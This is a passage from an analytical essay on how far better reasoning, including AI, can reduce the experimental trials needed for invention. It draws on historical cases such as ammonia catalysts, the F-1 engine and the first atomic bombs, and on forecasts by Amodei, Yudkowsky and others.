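Fritz Haber showed in 1909 that he could make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. He used a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, but his best options were osmium, which was extremely scarce, and uranium, which spoiled easily. The chemical company BASF wanted to make ammonia for fertilizer on an industrial scale, and Alwin Mittasch led its search for a cheaper catalyst.

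Mittasch's group tested small samples in removable holders, so that it could change them quickly and run many tests at once. Most forms of iron did poorly, but late in 1909 a sample of magnetite (an iron ore) from Gällivare in Sweden worked unexpectedly well. Mittasch suspected that its impurities were helping, so his group added other substances to pure iron, singly and in combination, to find which ones improved it and which poisoned it. The result was iron with small amounts of aluminium oxide and potassium oxide, which chemists now call promoters. BASF opened its first ammonia plant, at Oppau, in 1913, and catalysts of the same basic type are still in use.

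Published totals for BASF's catalyst search vary because sources count different things at different dates. The usual figures are about 2,500 materials in 6,500 tests by early 1912, and roughly 20,000 tests by the time the programme ended, some years after the plant had opened. BASF therefore had a working catalyst before it finished the 20,000 tests, and it ran many of them to check whether a better one existed.

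No theory available in 1909 could have predicted the winning mixture, and chemists are still working out why it performs so well. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports that the promoters form cement-like phases in the catalyst, and that their location affects its activity and stability. The active catalyst forms only during a preliminary activation step, so calculating the winning mixture would require predicting both what the original mixture turns into and how the finished material behaves.

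Even so, modern methods need far fewer tests than Mittasch's. In work on converting propane to propylene, a team found a promoter in a few weeks with fewer than 100 experiments, according to the Fritz Haber Institute's *Fast Learning Collaboration with BasCat* (2024). The resulting catalyst rivals those developed over decades. New Atlas reports that chemists at the University of New South Wales picked 13 promising metals for a new ammonia process. Including or omitting each metal gives 2¹³, or 8,192, possible combinations, even before varying the proportions. A machine-learning system narrowed these to 23 for testing.

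*Machine Learning Predictions of Novel Ammonia Synthesis Catalysts* describes a model trained on published results. Chemists made and tested catalysts based on its best predictions, which led to new and more active catalysts. This counts against the strongest version of Kelly's claim, since the old data contained useful information that nobody had extracted. But those data came from thousands of earlier experiments, and the chemists still had to test the model's predictions. For catalysts, then, the objection shows that fewer tests are needed, but it is a much weaker argument that testing can be skipped altogether.

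### The F-1 rocket engine

Five F-1 engines, each producing about 1.5 million pounds of thrust, powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Kerosene and liquid oxygen sprayed into each engine's combustion chamber through holes in the injector, a metal plate about a metre across. Under some conditions, the burning fuel and the pressure waves in the chamber reinforced each other, a problem called combustion instability. Sonny Morea, who managed the engine programme, told NASA that the instability could burn through the chamber in milliseconds.

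*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) describes 44 test firings of early injectors between January 1959 and May 1960. In 20 of them the engine became unstable on its own, with pressure swings larger than the average pressure in the chamber. In October 1962 Rocketdyne, the engine's manufacturer, set up a programme called Project First to solve the problem.

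The programme began with specific hypotheses rather than a blind search. Rocketdyne's *History* lists 18 potential causes that its stability committee considered, including a flexible nozzle, gas pockets in the fuel system and the spacing of the holes. Committee members presented several theories, and Rocketdyne found that acoustic theory, which treats the chamber rather like an organ pipe, did not explain the engine data. The members also disagreed about baffles, metal dividers that stick out from the injector and split its face into compartments.

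Engineers ran about 3,200 full-scale tests while developing the F-1, roughly 2,000 of them in Project First. They had fourteen basic hole patterns and fifteen baffle arrangements, which could have made 210 pairs, but Oefelein and Yang list only 32 combinations, some of which differ only in baffle length. Of the 1,976 tests their list covers, 1,307 used one combination, a modified version of an early pattern with 13 compartments.

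The most useful test was to set off a small bomb in the running engine. The final version of the bomb held 13.5 grains of explosive, less than a gram, and produced a pressure disturbance about as large as the average pressure in the chamber. Engineers then measured how long the disturbance took to die away. This showed them whether the engine would recover from a disturbance, even if they didn't know what might cause one in flight.

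No injector damped the waves without baffles. Larger fuel holes also helped, because they made larger droplets, which took longer to evaporate and burned farther from the injector. The 65 F-1 engines that flew on 13 Saturn V rockets from 1967 to 1973 had no combustion instability.

The objection is weaker here than in the other cases. Three decades after Project First began, Oefelein and Yang still regarded full-scale test data as the largest and most reliable source of information for designing better combustion chambers. Computers had improved enormously, but the calculation had to include interacting sprays, evaporating droplets, chemistry and turbulence. Better reasoning could still have saved some of the work. Baffles had already helped to stabilize the Atlas and H-1 engines, so the committee might have settled its argument about them sooner. But most of the tests refined one design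 and built confidence in it, and even with a much better theory, NASA would have wanted many of those tests before it put people on the rocket.

### Propellers and Vincenti's account of engineering

William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926, starting under a $4,000 contract from the government's aeronautics committee, the forerunner of NASA. They designed 125 propellers in families that differed in blade twist and other features of shape, according to Painter's *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (2023). Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes the wind tunnel and the first 48 models, each three feet across.

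Small models are useful because propellers of the same shape behave similarly when they move forward by the same fraction of their diameter in each turn. At 40 miles per hour and 1,500 turns a minute, a three-foot model moves forward about 2.35 feet per turn, or 0.78 of its diameter. A nine-foot propeller turning at the same rate moves forward by that fraction at 120 miles per hour. Durand and Lesley could therefore test different shapes, air speeds and turning rates in a small tunnel and use the results to estimate how full-sized propellers would perform.

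Durand and Lesley (1926) checked these estimates by comparing the models with full-sized propellers in flight. The efficiency was nearly the same, but the full-sized propellers produced 6 to 10% more thrust and absorbed 6 to 10% more power than estimated from the models. Durand and Lesley (1925) had already compared the model tests with calculations that treated each slice of a blade as a small wing. They concluded that no generally accepted theory was comprehensive enough to supply the corrections these calculations needed.

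Vincenti wrote about the propeller tests in 1979 and again in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. He treats them as a standard engineering method, in which designers who can't get reliable numbers from theory vary each feature in turn and record what happens. Engineers used the resulting catalogue for years to match propellers to engines and aircraft, without waiting for a complete theory.

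Vincenti fits this method into a broader account from the psychologist Donald Campbell, in which knowledge grows by "blind variation and selective retention". People try variations and keep the ones that work. Vincenti uses "blind" to mean that engineers cannot foresee the outcome, not that they choose at random, since they reject many ideas before testing anything. He says that trying things is the only way to gain entirely new knowledge. He adds that practice usually comes before theory in technology, as steam engines came before thermodynamics.

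The claim about entirely new knowledge is nearly true by definition, because an outcome someone could foresee would not be new in Vincenti's sense. The claim leaves open how much of a new machine lies beyond existing knowledge. Vincenti also allows for substitute trials, such as tests on models or calculations on paper. A simulation can therefore be one of his trials if it is accurate enough to separate good designs from bad ones.

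Propellers are the best case for the objection. Within a few years of the Stanford tests, aerodynamicists had a much better theory of the airflow around a propeller, and designers can now calculate most of what Durand and Lesley measured. A stronger theorist in 1916 might have made many of their tests unnecessary. But the calculations of 1925 still relied on wind-tunnel measurements of wing sections, so they replaced only some of the testing. Even a good theory needs to be tested to find out where it fails. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, Vincenti recalls testing wings at supersonic speeds for that kind of purpose between 1946 and 1948.

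### Skill that nobody has written down

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how tacit knowledge passes between laboratories. A TEA laser produces its beam by passing an electrical discharge across a tube of gas at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the design in 1970, and several British laboratories tried to copy it. Collins found that none succeeded from written accounts alone. The successful teams all had contact with people who had built a working laser, and talking to somebody who only knew about it was not enough.

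Collins later followed a physicist, Bob Harrison, who was building his second TEA laser. Harrison had a working one to compare it with, but he still had trouble getting the new one to run. Certain electrical leads had to be short, for example, which a builder could easily miss when copying the circuit diagram.

Some of this knowledge was tacit only because nobody had noticed that it mattered. An expert in circuits could have calculated in 1970 that long leads slow the electrical discharge, so a better reasoner might well have worked out what the papers omitted, but would still have had to suspect the leads among dozens of other details. Collins's study therefore shows that written instructions were inadequate for the physicists who used them, but not how far a better reader could have filled the gaps.

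In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that if nuclear weapons designers stopped working and did not train successors, their skill could disappear even though the documents survived. They interviewed designers and other staff from the American weapons laboratories, who described design as a matter of judgement as well as calculation. The computer programs contained approximations, and designers learned from nuclear tests when to trust them. If that skill were lost, people could build nuclear weapons again, as they first did during the Second World War, but they would have to reinvent part of it.

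The United States stopped testing nuclear explosives in 1992. Its laboratories have since maintained the weapons with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so assessing existing designs has depended less on continued full-scale testing than some designers feared. But those weapons are based on designs that had already exploded successfully, and the laboratories check their models against data from more than a thousand earlier tests.

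## The case that better reasoning could shorten development

Some people accept that inventors have always needed many trials, but think the number depends as much on the inventor as on the problem. *Think Twice* (2013), a blog post replying to Kelly, suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn. The post doesn't derive those figures, but there are good reasons to think the number can vary widely. Natural selection needs far more trials than engineers do, and a well-chosen test can rule out many designs at once.

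### Evolution and engineers

Natural selection works by trial and error alone. Mutations change organisms at random, and a change tends to spread if its carriers leave more offspring. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses two standard formulas to show how slow this is. If a mutation gives its carriers a fractional advantage *s* in a population of *N*, then approximately:

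chance that the mutation spreads to everyone = 2*s*

generations it takes to spread = 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s*

In a population of 500,000, an improvement that gives a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading, so 94 out of 100 such improvements die out by bad luck. A successful one takes 875 generations to spread, or about 22,000 years at 25 years per human generation.

Natural selection can work on many mutations at once, but if a mutation helps only in combination with another, selection can't favor it until the other is common. Selection also can't plan ahead, because every intermediate form has to survive. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which is efficient but has evolved only a few times, including in ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes most of a cell's fuel. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and make an axle that is useless until the wheel is attached.

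Comparing natural selection with the Wright brothers shows that foresight can replace an enormous number of trials. The Wrights found a good wing in about two months, using 200 model wings or fewer. But they could learn from birds and Lilienthal's gliders, and natural selection still makes things that no engineer can, such as a body that grows from one cell and heals its own wounds. The comparison also doesn't show how many more trials a mind with much better foresight than ours would save.

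Humans are probably some way from the limit, since they have missed inventions that were within their reach. *Think Twice* mentions the hot-air balloon, which first flew in 1783, although the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the means to make one.

### Twenty tests or half a million

Suppose that exactly one of a million possible designs works. Someone who tries them one by one will need about 500,000 trials on average. Someone who can devise a test that shows which half of the designs contains the right one will have 500,000 candidates left after one test, 250,000 after two and a single design after about 20, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The gap widens as the number of designs grows:

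| Possible designs | Average trials, one by one | Tests that halve the possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 500 | 10 |
| 1 million | about 500,000 | 20 |
| 1 billion | about 500 million | 30 |

*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no test reveals at most one bit of information, so no strategy can do much better than this. Generalized binary search is the strategy of always choosing the test that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) studies when this strategy comes close to the ideal number of tests, mainly for cases where the right answer is among the candidates and the results contain no errors.

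Engineers often can't count on either condition. If the right answer isn't among the candidates, even twenty perfect tests will lead to a wrong one. Before Fairbairn and Hodgkinson tested their iron beams, nobody would have listed the buckling of thin plates as the main danger to the Menai bridge. If each result has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the minimum rises from 20 tests to about 38, and if the chance is four in ten, it rises to nearly 700.

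The argument also assumes that somebody can devise and build tests that halve the possibilities. Tests that split them unevenly provide much less information. If each test has a 1% chance of a "yes", finding one design in a million takes about 250 tests at best.

Whether good tests exist depends partly on the problem. In the ammonia search at the University of New South Wales, including or omitting each of 13 metals gave 8,192 combinations. If each metal helped or harmed the catalyst regardless of the others, 13 comparisons would be enough to find the best combination. If the result for one combination gave no information about the rest, even a superintelligence would have to test them all to find the best one. Most real problems lie somewhere in between, and a better reasoner could solve them with fewer tests if they contain regularities that others have missed.

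A test can also have more than two possible results. A measurement with a thousand distinguishable readings can provide up to about ten bits of information, as much as ten yes-or-no tests. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a fast thinker could run many tests at once and untangle the complicated results afterwards. It could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very intelligent reasoners must sometimes wait for results, but they expect this to slow AI down less than most people assume.

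### AI systems in invented worlds

Researchers can test whether the number of experiments needed to solve a problem depends on the reasoner by giving different AI systems the same problem and the same budget. For *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Wiemann, Smith and colleagues built 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws of motion, in which, for example, forces change over time or come from invisible particles. In each round, an AI model chose the starting positions and speeds of test particles, then saw their paths. To pass, it had to predict new paths accurately and explain the law.

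The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% with five attempts at each. GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, passed only about 1% and 5%, so the newer model could pass worlds with a number of experiments that was far too small for the older one.

Wiemann and colleagues also had a computer choose the particles' starting positions at random. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did worse with these positions than with ones they chose themselves, while the open-source models did about equally badly either way. Better reasoning did not make the experiments unnecessary, though, since Claude kept improving as its budget rose from 2 rounds to 16, and the main cause of failure was too little experimentation.

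Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put 12 models in a simulated room containing balls and boxes and didn't tell them there was anything to discover. One law of physics was different in 14 of the 15 versions of the room. GPT-6-Astra identified the altered law and supported it with evidence in about a sixth of its runs, and the other 11 models never did.

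One of GPT-6-Astra's successes is an example of a good test. When a red ball and a blue ball collided, both changed colour, and a second collision changed them back. Either the balls were swapping colours or each was flipping between red and blue. Repeating the collision would not have shown which, so GPT-6-Astra collided two red balls. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 did not help GPT-6-Astra, which stopped after about 40 in both cases. When Yang and colleagues told it that the laws might be different and gave it a clue, its success rate rose from 17% to 29%, and it used fewer turns. But when they prevented it from building instruments, such as pendulums and weighing platforms, its success rate fell to 5%, which supports the view that development depends on prerequisite tools.

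These abilities are improving quickly. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that AI models became much better over six months at working out the rules of five invented worlds, although the gains varied between fields such as chemistry and genetics. Still, real engineering problems are seldom as simple as a simulated world, which may follow one short rule and where an experiment takes almost no time.

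### The falling apple

Yudkowsky made his best-known claim about learning from little data in a 2008 story, *That Alien Message*, in which stars brighten and dim in a pattern that sends Earth about one bit per second. The first instalment contains 4,194,304 bits (about half a megabyte), and the next arrives ten years later. People on this Earth are much cleverer on average than we are, and they spend the years between instalments analysing the data. By the fifth instalment, they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe and can predict nearly everything in the message. The senders think so slowly that they never realize how much they have revealed.

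Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would be seriously considering the theory, though it might still prefer Newton's. But he accepts that one bit of information can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, and that it reveals nothing about anything unrelated to it.

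A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that the apple is nearly useless as evidence for either theory. The frames would show the apple speeding up as it fell, but not why. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, for example, or the ground might pull on everything equally. To reach Newton's explanation, the superintelligence would have to suppose that there was an unseen object vastly heavier than anything in the frames.

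Even if it guessed that masses attract each other, it could not tell how the force changes with distance, because the effect on a falling apple is too small for any webcam to detect. Under Newton's law, which makes gravity weaken with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, the apple's acceleration changes by about 3 parts in 10 million over a one-metre fall. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, the change would be about 5 parts in 10 million.

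Filming two apples would not help much. If they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart, their gravity moves each of them by only about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a figure about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than their gravity does. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s, he needed a purpose-built apparatus shielded from moving air.

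Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses considered. The objection would be convincing if he had meant that the frames would make it likely. A mind that listed every simple law of physics would have general relativity on the list before it saw an apple. But someone who wants to build something has to know which law on the list is true, and three frames don't provide enough evidence to determine that.

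A common reply is that a real AI would start with the whole scientific literature, which contains the results of millions of experiments. titotal agrees that a real system would be far less constrained than the one in the story. Yudkowsky thinks that even a superintelligence might need a while to build advanced tools in the thirteenth century, but he finds such a delay less plausible today, when so much data exists.

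Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of new data needed to reach a conclusion. In one experiment described in *Think Twice*, half the participants recognized Napoleon in a picture of 42 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to store. They already knew his face, so they only needed enough information to distinguish it from the other faces they knew.

Existing data can also contain answers that nobody has noticed. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, by roughly a hundredth of a degree per century. Einstein explained the difference with general relativity in 1915. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this explanation was already good evidence for the theory, so physicists did not need to wait for the eclipse observations of 1919. A better reasoner might have found the theory decades earlier, but would still have needed the measurements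 of Mercury's position that astronomers had made over generations.

Reasoning can make some experiments unnecessary when somebody has already made the relevant measurements. How much it can shorten the development of a new technology depends on which measurements are missing and how hard they are to make.

### Rockets and satellites

Some designers have been right about a technology long before anyone could build it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives two examples in defence of exploratory engineering, the practice of using known physical law to design systems that cannot yet be built.

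In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that rockets could reach space. He derived this equation from the laws of motion:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

A rocket has to gain about 9 kilometres per second to reach orbit, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh nearly 8 times as much as the empty one. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of roughly 1 kilometre per second, so the fuelled rocket would have to weigh about 8,000 times as much. Tsiolkovsky could therefore recommend liquid fuel 41 years before any rocket reached space.

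The British writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1945 that three satellites above the equator could relay radio and television signals around most of the world. Each would circle the Earth once a day, so it would appear fixed in the sky. Anyone with an astronomy book could have worked out how high the satellites needed to be. The square of an orbit's period is proportional to the cube of its radius, and the Moon orbits at 384,000 kilometres in 27.3 days. A one-day orbit must therefore be about 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre, or 36,000 above the ground. The first satellite in such an orbit went up in 1964.

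Tsiolkovsky and Clarke both chose questions that known laws and existing measurements could answer. Tsiolkovsky's equation did not explain how to keep a large engine from destroying itself. To work that out, Rocketdyne ran about 2,000 full-scale tests in Project First alone. Clarke expected people to live on his relay stations and did not foresee how well small electronic devices would work without a crew.

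### The uranium and plutonium bombs

The uranium bomb is a more impressive case, because the designers had to get a whole machine right the first time. The United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without having exploded one like it before. A gun inside the bomb fired one piece of uranium into another. Together the pieces exceeded the critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction, in which neutrons released by splitting atoms split more atoms.

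The designers had no full test to rely on. Enriched uranium was so scarce that a full test would have used up most of the supply. But they did have many measurements. Physicists had measured how readily neutrons split uranium-235, the form of uranium the bomb used, and how many neutrons each split released. They also brought pieces of uranium closer and closer to a critical mass. In early 1945 Otto Frisch's group dropped a slug of uranium compound through a hole in a larger assembly, which sustained a fast chain reaction for a small fraction of a second. Other teams fired the gun with ordinary uranium, which cannot explode.

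An earlier estimate shows how much these measurements mattered. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams, assuming that nearly every neutron that hit a uranium-235 nucleus would split it. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, about 80 times as much. Their reasoning showed that a bomb might be possible, but their numbers were too inaccurate for anyone to build one from them.

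The designers at first planned to use a gun for plutonium as well. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group measured plutonium made in a reactor and found that its atoms split on their own far too often. The neutrons this released would have started the chain reaction before the two pieces were fully together, and the bomb would have blown itself apart with little force. The laboratory turned to implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it. The squeeze had to be almost perfectly even, and nobody could calculate with confidence whether it would be. The team therefore tested a complete device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, three weeks before the United States dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

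The difference between the two bombs suggests that measurements of the parts can replace a test of the whole when few quantities are uncertain and physicists can measure most of them separately, as with the uranium bomb. In the plutonium bomb, many explosive charges had to work together at pressures that were hard to reproduce without detonating a complete bomb.

The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, also relied on measurements. Yudkowsky notes that Enrico Fermi correctly calculated that the chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. But Fermi and his colleagues had already built about thirty smaller piles to measure how neutrons multiplied in them.

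These examples may make theory look more reliable than it is, because people remember predictions that came true. Epoch AI warns that it selected its own examples and that the record might look worse if we could see all the failures. Even if only ten of a thousand published designs for future machines had been right, those ten would probably be the famous ones.

Nuclear weapons designers also made a prediction that failed. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it was 15, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. They had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, the more common form of lithium in the bomb's fuel, would add almost nothing to the explosion.

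## The case that thinking helps but physical work sets the pace

Dario Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience before he headed the AI company Anthropic. He expects AI to speed up research greatly, but doubts that it can get around the time experiments take. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes hypothetical AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Millions of copies would run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, and they could control laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

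He disagrees both with people who think such systems would add very little and with people who think they would transform the world within days, since the systems would still have to build hardware and wait for results. He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would help with a given task. Just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot, a biologist waiting for cells to grow gains little by being cleverer.

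### Five limits on what intelligence can do

Amodei lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent researcher. He expects them to slow AI heavily at first and to matter less as it finds ways around them:

| Limit | Example | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments build on earlier ones | Learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
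| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | In biology, better tools for measuring and altering cells; in chaotic systems, very little |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Improve the trials, or make them cheaper and less necessary |
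| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy | None |

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double at a steady rate, then:

how far ahead one can predict = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ error at the start)

If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten days to the forecast. Still, a designer can sometimes build a machine that works without the forecast. For example, the baffles in the F-1 engine damped disturbances that nobody could predict.

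### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic behind Amodei's position is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Suppose that AI makes a share *s* of a project's time go *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone. Then:

speed-up of the whole project = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

Take a ten-year project with six years of thought and four years of physical work, so that *s* is 0.6:

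| Thought | Physical work | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | Normal speed | 10 years | none |
| 100 times faster | Normal speed | 4.06 years | about 2.5 times |
| Normal speed | 4 times faster | 7 years | about 1.4 times |
| 100 times faster | 4 times faster | 1.06 years | about 9.4 times |

Speeding up thought further would hardly help, because even instant thought would leave four years of physical work. Speeding up the physical work saves three years whether or not AI does the thinking. Those three years are less than a third of the project without AI but almost three-quarters of the project with it, so faster experiments become more valuable as thinking speeds up.

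The formula treats the amount of physical work as fixed, but better thinking could reduce it. Suppose the four years consist of eight rounds of experiments lasting six months each. A researcher who needs only two rounds will finish the physical work in one year, even though no experiment runs any faster. Amodei allows for this in a footnote, suggesting that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments and so make the second more useful. He and people who expect a superintelligence to skip most experiments disagree about how many rounds it would need, and Amdahl's law doesn't determine that number.

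### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei forecasts that powerful AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's law, even instant thought can't speed up research tenfold unless physical work takes at most a tenth of the time now. Its share seems larger than that in biology, because experiments on living things are slow. His forecast therefore probably requires AI to reduce the number of experiments or the time each one takes, as well as the time spent thinking.

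He bases the forecast on a small number of discoveries, mostly tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He estimates that biologists make about one such discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make them, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many came from small projects that nobody thought promising at first. Most don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

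Amodei also argues that some of these discoveries came years late. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn them into a tool for general gene editing. This example is weaker than it looks, because some of those years went into collecting data, and a better reasoner could not simply have skipped that time. Researchers first reported in 2005 that parts of these sequences matched the DNA of viruses, a clue that bacteria used them for defence. They found the matches by searching databases of gene sequences, which were far too small in the 1980s.

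Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. These views can be consistent, even though 1,000 years of progress in ten also averages 100 a year. AI could run a huge number of projects in parallel, but each would still need several rounds of experiments in sequence, which may not fit into a single year.

Clinical trials are the slowest of these experiments. Amodei blames bureaucracy for some of the delay, but says much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs about a twenty-fifth as many patients. He thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year. A drug for ageing would still take decades to test, because the result takes that long to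 appear, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted it. He notes that people might double the human lifespan within the decade without yet knowing it.

Amodei told the health news site STAT in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. His reasons were the limits of current AI, researchers' ability to use it and the infrastructure around them. In a November 2026 video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease would be "relics of the past in less than a decade".

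In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* (2026), Stjepan Kalinic collected the drug industry's replies to Amodei's forecast. Dave Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, thought it unlikely because biology is still mostly unmapped and randomized trials in people take the longest. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals said that his company had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a working drug on its own. Leiden's experience is with existing products, so it is weak evidence about the far more capable systems in Amodei's forecast. Ricks's point about trials would apply to those systems too.

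### Critics who think the limits would give way

Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. Several commenters on the online forum LessWrong complained that he treats today's limits as nearly fixed. One wrote that he seems to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for 5 to 10 years, when it could become far smarter and much more numerous. Another doubted that anyone could be confident there was no way around most of the limits he describes, since AI could put more intellectual work into each one than civilization has put into any subject.

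The critics also expect physical work to speed up. One suggested that molecular nanotechnology would make experiments much faster, and that even humanlike robots could speed them up at least tenfold. Another expected energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035 if AI surpassed top human experts in 2027 and humanity went as fast as it could. Production would have to double about every three months for eight years, and would end at roughly a million times the power the Earth receives from the Sun, so most of the equipment would have to be in space.

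Some of this criticism is unfair, because Amodei says he expects AI to find ways around most of the limits. He also thinks AI will probably help build smarter AI, though he expects each gain in intelligence to help less than the one before. The disagreement is mainly about how soon the limits would loosen, and neither he nor his critics work that out for particular machines. The appeal to nanotechnology is also partly circular, since somebody would have to develop it through ordinary experiments before it could speed up others. Robots are a stronger example because people already make them.

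Epoch AI proposes studying one technology at a time. A researcher would define the technology, assume how many AI workers there are, how fast they work and what machines they control, and estimate how long they would take to build it. If AIs no better than human experts could do it in three years, smarter ones should not need longer. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour. He found that the system could double in size in a matter of weeks. That is fast enough for the LessWrong forecast, at least on Earth, but his estimate assumes that the robots already exist.

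### Institutions and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give human constraints the most weight of Amodei's five limits. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by what AI can do. They link Amodei's forecast to a view they call technological determinism, in which superintelligence overcomes every obstacle. That label doesn't fit his essay well, because the essay includes human constraints and expects trials to take time.

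They criticize people who point out that clinical trials are slow without asking what prevents computer models from replacing some tests, or how regulators could change their procedures. Institutional delays are a weaker limit than physical ones because people can change the rules for trials but not the growth rate of a cell. These delays also affect widespread use more than invention. A laboratory might build a working machine years before a hospital or factory could adopt it.

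Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. If the gap persists, AI may become very good at improving a design against a known measure but remain much worse at deciding what to build or noticing that the measure is wrong. For example, someone who calculated only the strength of Stephenson's iron beams would have missed the buckling.

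### What progress in mathematics shows

Mathematics is the best evidence that AI can improve very quickly on tasks whose answers can be checked. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) recalls that in 2023 AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. *AI #196* (thezvi) reports that in November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

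This progress helped change the mind of Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had earlier expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because researchers can measure whether a change improves a model, and can give AI systems a lot of practice. Better AI researchers would then produce AI that is better at everything else. Toby Ord, a philosopher, objected that AI systems can prove theorems but have shown little sign of asking profound new questions. Patel replied that they had solved a prize problem without that ability, and that AI companies care more about results than theory.

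Patel agrees with Kapoor's group that AI does best on verifiable tasks, but they disagree about how verifiable AI research is. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts that AI is still worse than humans at almost everything, and that a model able to solve prize problems can't edit his videos. He expects fast progress in AI research to close such gaps.

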